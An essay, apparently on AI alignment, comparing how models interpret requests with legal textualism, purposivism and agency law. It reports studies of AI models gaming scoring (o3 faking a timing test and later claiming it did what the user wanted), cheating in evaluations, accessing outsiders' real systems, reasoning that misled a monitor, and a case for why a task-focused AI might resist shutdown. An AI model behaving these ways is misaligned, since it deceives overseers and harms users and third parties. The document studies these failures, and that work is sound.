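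Following the text is also less predictable than it sounds. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of" sex protected gay and transgender workers. The majority held that it did and the dissenters, in two opinions, held that it did not, yet the justices claimed in all three opinions to follow the public meaning of the words in 1964. *Faces of Formalism*, a 2026 law review article, uses the case to distinguish two things people want from textualism, faithfulness to what the lawmaker enacted and a predictable, rule-bound method. These often conflict because a careful search for what the words originally meant is hard to reduce to rules. An AI would face the same choice. It could read words mechanically, which might be predictable but would sometimes apply a ban on vehicles to an ambulance, or it could ask what they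 mean in context, which again requires judgment.

### How much of this applies to a user's request?

The main difference between a user and a legislature is that an AI can often ask the user what they meant, while a judge can't ask the Congress of 1964. When the choice between two plausible readings matters, asking a short question is usually better than applying either theory of interpretation. Asking removes some of the need to guess, so it weakens the case for following the purpose as much as the case for following the words. It helps less when an agent works for hours while its user is asleep.

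Two of the best reasons for textualism are also weaker for an AI assistant. The first is that people need notice of what the law requires. As Sales points out, a legislature addresses the people who are subject to its laws, and they have to work out from those laws how to act. It would be unfair to punish them under a hidden purpose. Usually only the user relies on the wording of a hotel request, so the assistant misleads nobody else by looking past it. The second reason is that a statute may be a compromise. Kovner notes that some legislators may support a bill only after adding limits that serve quite different aims from its sponsors'. A single user has rarely had to bargain with anyone, although a couple or a company may have.

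Both reasons apply much better to the rulebook that a company writes for its model. Users and outside businesses need to predict what the model will do, and they can read a published rule but not the thoughts of its drafters. A rulebook may also be a compromise, for instance between employees who want a more useful model and others who want a more cautious one. And the model can't normally ask the drafters a question during a conversation, although the company can revise the text later.

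*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) goes further and describes AI models as closely analogous to judges. Both apply general language and past examples to new situations, and when these support more than one answer, both need some other basis for choosing. The comparison works well for a model applying its developer's principles, which is Caputo's main use of it. It is less convincing for a model carrying out a user's request, such as booking a hotel, because a judge is not supposed to take instructions from either party, whereas an assistant works for the user, who can overrule it.

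### How models interpret written rules

He and colleagues tested how consistently AI models apply such principles. They took 56 rules from a constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and reworded them as requirements, such as "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether the AI's answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. To save computing costs, the researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and only the five most disputed rules on the full set of 5,000.

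For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. These figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, because one dissenter is enough to break the consensus. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual verdict 13% of the time, they would fail to agree in about half of all cases. Some of the disagreement was probably also about whether a rule applied at all, since it is hard to say whether an answer about spreadsheets, for example, indicates a desire for humanity's benefit.

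To compare degrees of disagreement, He and colleagues used entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With base-2 logarithms and yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers then told the judges how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. One called for a narrow reading, which the researchers compared to textualism, and another for a broad reading, which they compared to purposivism. The rest came from more specific legal maxims. On the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. Many strategies reduced disagreement over the rule about assumptions, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Prescribing a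 method therefore doesn't replace writing a clearer rule, and He and colleagues also developed a procedure that rewrites rules to reduce disagreement.

To see which way the models leaned without guidance, they also took the conversations where the narrow and broad instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict it had given with neither instruction. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading, although most leaned towards the narrow reading on a few rules, such as one against offending non-western cultural traditions.

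A broad reading is not always a purposive one, so the models' broad readings don't show that they are natural purposivists. In *Holy Trinity*, Justice Brewer used the law's purpose to read it more narrowly than its words. Kovner describes a more recent example, *Mellouli v. Lynch* (2015), about a law for deporting people convicted under any law "relating to" a drug on the federal list. Kansas banned 306 drugs, all but nine of which were on that list. The Supreme Court agreed that "relating to" was a broad phrase, but held that a conviction under the Kansas law did not count, partly because it inferred that Congress had not meant to go that far.

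The experiment also provides little evidence about obedience to users. The models were judging whether someone else's answer complied with a general rule, not carrying out a request, and they had no user to ask. Greater agreement among the five models would not show that they had interpreted the rule correctly, since they could all make the same mistake.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

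Both companies have published instructions that reject strict literalism. In its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Under the first version, from May 2024, a model talking to a user in real time should ask when a request is noticeably unclear, but a model whose output goes straight into another program should by default answer without asking.

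In its January 2026 constitution, a much longer successor to the rules that He and colleagues tested, Anthropic asks Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, neither too literal nor too liberal. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request, so if it notices a second bug while fixing the first, it should mention the second but not necessarily fix it. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

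These instructions are close to section 2.02. The words and the context together determine what the user meant, and the user's deeper goal fills gaps in the request but doesn't replace it.

Anthropic takes a more purposive approach to interpreting its constitution. Where the text needs interpretation, Claude should choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, based on the words, Anthropic's explanations of its reasoning, and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions. Luxi He and colleagues had complained that AI constitutions lacked an equivalent of the committee reports that help judges interpret statutes, and Anthropic's explanations partly provide one. But in Manning's view, this kind of reading makes it hard for drafters to set firm limits.

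Anthropic prefers to cultivate Claude's judgment rather than rely on rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it concedes that rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to spot. For a short list of especially dangerous actions, such as helping to create biological weapons, it uses fixed prohibitions that Claude should not weigh against anything else.

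## Intentions that are ignored, harmful or in conflict

Rules for interpreting instructions help only if a model acts on its interpretation. Some models can correctly state what the user wants and still do something else.

### Understanding a request and cheating on it

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this behaviour in o3, an OpenAI model. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, gave o3 programming tasks and scored the results automatically. One task was to write a program that did a calculation quickly. o3's program looked up the answer the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that it seemed to take almost no time. Researchers call this reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

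METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. After cheating on some other tasks, it reliably answered that it had done what the user wanted. These answers are weak evidence of what o3 considered while it was working, because a model may recognise a cheat only when someone asks about it. But on one task METR also told o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

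More recent models also cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability, where the rules limit what a model may attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, and then took it.

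How often this happens varies greatly by model. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 are from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The others are from a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

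| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A low rate of cheating in one setting doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", a fairly clear sign that it was unwanted.

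Better interpretation can't fix this, since o3's ten answers about the user's intention were already correct. Clearer rules would help with the cases that AISI suspects were misunderstandings, but the rest arise because training rewarded cheating, which, as METR explains, often earns a high score. Punishing the cheats that developers catch may teach a model to cheat less visibly, so METR suggests fixing the scoring system instead whenever a model finds a flaw in it. Some agents already hide what they do. METR's list of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 entries, and 25 of them involved both exceeding the task's limits and some form of deception.

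Christiano's definition handles these cases well. An AI that knows the user would object to a shortcut and takes it anyway is not trying to do what the user wants. A definition based on reliability would group it with an AI that tries to do what the user wants but makes mistakes.

### When is a mistake a failure to try?

Christiano's assistant with the apples makes an honest mistake and still counts as aligned. Four incidents that Anthropic examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) are harder to classify. In each, a Claude model taking part in a security exercise gained access to real computer systems belonging to outsiders. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

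In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. On that account, the models resemble the assistant with the apples. In September, Anthropic called the models misaligned because it now thought they had read the evidence with bias and pursued the task recklessly.

The evidence of bias is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

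People who sincerely want to help can also reason badly, so biased reasoning alone doesn't show that an AI lacks good intentions. A better test is whether it would have acted differently if it had known better. The assistant with the apples would put them back if it learned that its principal prefers oranges. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan, and added evidence that the target was real. The share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped using that route only when the inserted text stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. So the model was not indifferent to harming outsiders, but it treated any doubt about whether the target was real as permission to continue.

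Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so more evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the model touched the company's system in 23% of reruns, down from about 69%, and an explicit prohibition in the instructions reduced this to zero. This looks much more like an honest error, though a careless one. The model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, and when researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none.

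Criminal law has terms for this difference. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. Christiano's definition needs a similar distinction. An assistant that is trying to do what its principal wants has a reason to care whether it has guessed correctly what that is. If it notices a serious risk that its principal would object but neither checks nor stops, it isn't trying to do what its principal wants. If it never notices the risk, it is incompetent but may still be aligned. By this test, Mythos 5 was misaligned, and Opus 4.7 is a borderline case.

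The test depends on what an AI noticed, and the AI's own account of that may be misleading. Anthropic regretted drawing such firm conclusions in July from what the models wrote about their beliefs. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The agency-law rule that an agent's belief must be reasonable is easier to apply, because an outsider can judge this without deciding whether the belief was sincere.

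### What intention leaves out

An AI that understands its principal perfectly and tries hard to help can still do great harm if the principal wants harm. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI might be aligned with. For the wedding guest who asked for the best hotel in Speedway, they would work roughly as follows.

| Target | The AI does what... | In the hotel case |
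|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | It books the $1,000 room |
| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | It finds a good room at a normal price |
| Revealed preferences | the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | It books the kind of hotel the guest usually picks |
| Informed preferences | the person would want if rational and informed | It books what the guest would choose after learning about the race |
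| Interests | is objectively best for the person | It may suggest staying with the cousin and saving the money |
| Values | is morally right, as the person or society defines it | It won't cancel a stranger's booking to free up a room |

Christiano's "what H wants" could mean the second, third or fourth of these, depending on what "wants" means. The first five concern one person, and only the last takes everyone else into account. Following a principal's intention protects other people only if the principal cares about them. This is why InstructGPT produced more offensive text than GPT-3 when told to be offensive.

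Aligning AI with values raises the question of whose values. Gabriel thought the task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. He did not think developers should look for the one true moral theory and build it in.

### Law as a limit on obedience

Existing law is one possible source of such principles. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals but should refuse to break the law for them. They are particularly concerned about governments. An official who wants something illegal done today needs other people to do it, and some of them may refuse or report it. Perfectly obedient AI agents would let the official avoid that risk.

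Kolt and colleagues and Boeglin also want AI to comply with the law. One reason is legitimacy. If a developer decides what its model will refuse to do, a small group of employees sets limits for millions of users, whereas laws, at least in a democracy, come from institutions that the public can influence. Law is also far more detailed than any company's list of principles, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. Human agents already have to obey the law when they act for a principal.

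This limit is separate from the question of what the principal means. A court may understand exactly what a legislature meant by a statute and still strike it down because the constitution gave the legislature no power to enact it. Similarly, an AI could fully understand an illegal request and still refuse it.

An obvious objection to requiring AI agents to follow the law is that laws can be unjust. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and an AI that always followed the law would have refused to help them. O'Keefe and colleagues reduce this problem by concentrating on high-stakes uses, such as government, and on core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The problem remains, though, because the 1850 Act was itself partly a criminal law. Anyone who defends law-following has to argue that AI agents free to break bad laws would also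 break good ones, and that this would be worse than obeying the bad ones. That is plausible while nobody can verify an AI's moral judgment, but it depends on how good today's legal systems are, and it is much less plausible under a dictatorship.

Law is also incomplete. It permits a good deal of cruelty and dishonesty, and many crimes depend on the offender's state of mind, which is hard to establish for a machine. These gaps matter less when law is used as a limit on what an AI may do than they would if it were a complete guide to conduct, because developers can add their own limits, such as Anthropic's fixed prohibitions.

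An AI that follows the law must still choose between the law's letter and its purpose. If it applied the law literally, it would refuse to help Justice Brewer's prisoner escape from the burning prison.

### When principals disagree

Christiano's definition assumes a single principal, but a commercial assistant usually answers to at least three: the company that developed the model, the business that built a product with it, and the person using the product. In Desai and Riedl's example, an agent buys at $450 when an offer of $425 is available. The purchase would comply with a $500 limit set by the user. If the agent had simply missed the cheaper offer, Christiano would call the purchase an error.

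But suppose the business running the agent earns a commission on the more expensive sale and has told the agent to favour that seller. The agent is then doing what one principal wants at the other's expense. Whether it is intent-aligned depends on whose intention counts.

Agency law deals with conflicts of interest through a duty of loyalty. Under the Restatement, an agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not secretly profit from the other side of the deal. It may act for two principals in the same transaction if it deals with both in good faith and tells each about the other and about any facts likely to affect their judgment. By that standard, a travel website's assistant could recommend hotels that pay a commission as long as it told the user about the commission. The user could then ask for a cheaper room or go elsewhere.

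Developers have mostly dealt with conflicting intentions by ranking the parties. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the business customer's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution has a similar order but adds protections for users. A business may restrict what Claude does for users, for example by limiting it to questions about the business's products, but may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. An instruction to hide a cheaper fare from a user would at least come close to breaking that rule.

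A ranking determines whose instruction prevails, but it can't be derived from anyone's instruction, because each party might prefer to come first, so the developer decides how to divide authority. Rankings are less useful when the principal is a group. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Seth Herd asks how an AI should resolve conflicting instructions from members of a group, and who takes over if the principal dies. He has no good answers, but doubts that the difficulty will stop developers from building AI that follows instructions.

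### The advantage of an AI that can be corrected

A defender of intent alignment can accept most of these criticisms. Christiano never offered the definition as a full account of good conduct, and it is compatible with legal limits and with rules about whose instructions count. The defender can also point to a serious weakness in the main alternative, an AI that acts on its own values.

If developers tried to build an AI that promotes human welfare but got the idea of welfare slightly wrong, the AI would have a reason to resist correction, because by its standards anyone who changed its values would be making the world worse. An AI that tries to do what its principal wants has a reason to stop when told to. It also has a reason to answer truthfully when the principal asks what it is doing, which makes mistakes easier to find, so developers would not have to get everything right at the first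 attempt. For these reasons, Herd would probably choose instruction-following over human values as the target for the first AI with broadly human abilities, although he thinks nobody should be building one yet.

Herd also describes how the plan could fail. Current training rewards a model for carrying out the latest instruction, but a very capable AI that cared only about finishing its current task would have a reason to prevent interruptions, because it can't finish if someone switches it off. This danger comes from pursuing the particular thing the principal asked for. On Christiano's *de dicto* reading, the AI cares about the task only because the principal wants it done, so it drops the task when the principal's wishes change, but training may not produce that motive. Herd's best suggestion, which he says feels like "a clumsy hack", is to give the AI standing instructions in order of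 priority: shut down when told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then pursue the current task.

Anthropic's experiments give some idea of how well current models accept correction. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. The model obeyed the correction and then drifted back to the task fairly quickly. Other results were better. One model, told that it could abandon an impossible exercise without penalty, abandoned it in every rerun soon after its target disappeared. Another tried to give up eight times during the real incident, but the command for giving up was broken. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to evade oversight.

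An AI that is easy to correct is only an advantage if the right people correct it. Herd warns that a faithful AI would also carry out foolish or malicious instructions, and that the danger grows as more people control such systems. A commenter on his post thought that refusal rules would become inadequate as AI grows more capable, because it could cause harm in too many ways for anyone to list. The commenter concluded that AI would need to weigh for itself how its actions affect other people sooner than Herd expected.

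Legal limits would stop an AI from following some of these instructions while still allowing its developer to correct it. The AI could refuse to help with a crime and still let the developer switch it off or retrain it. But a developer who can retrain an AI can also train it to ignore the law, so the limits would protect the public from the developer only if regulators, courts or the developer's own staff could intervene.
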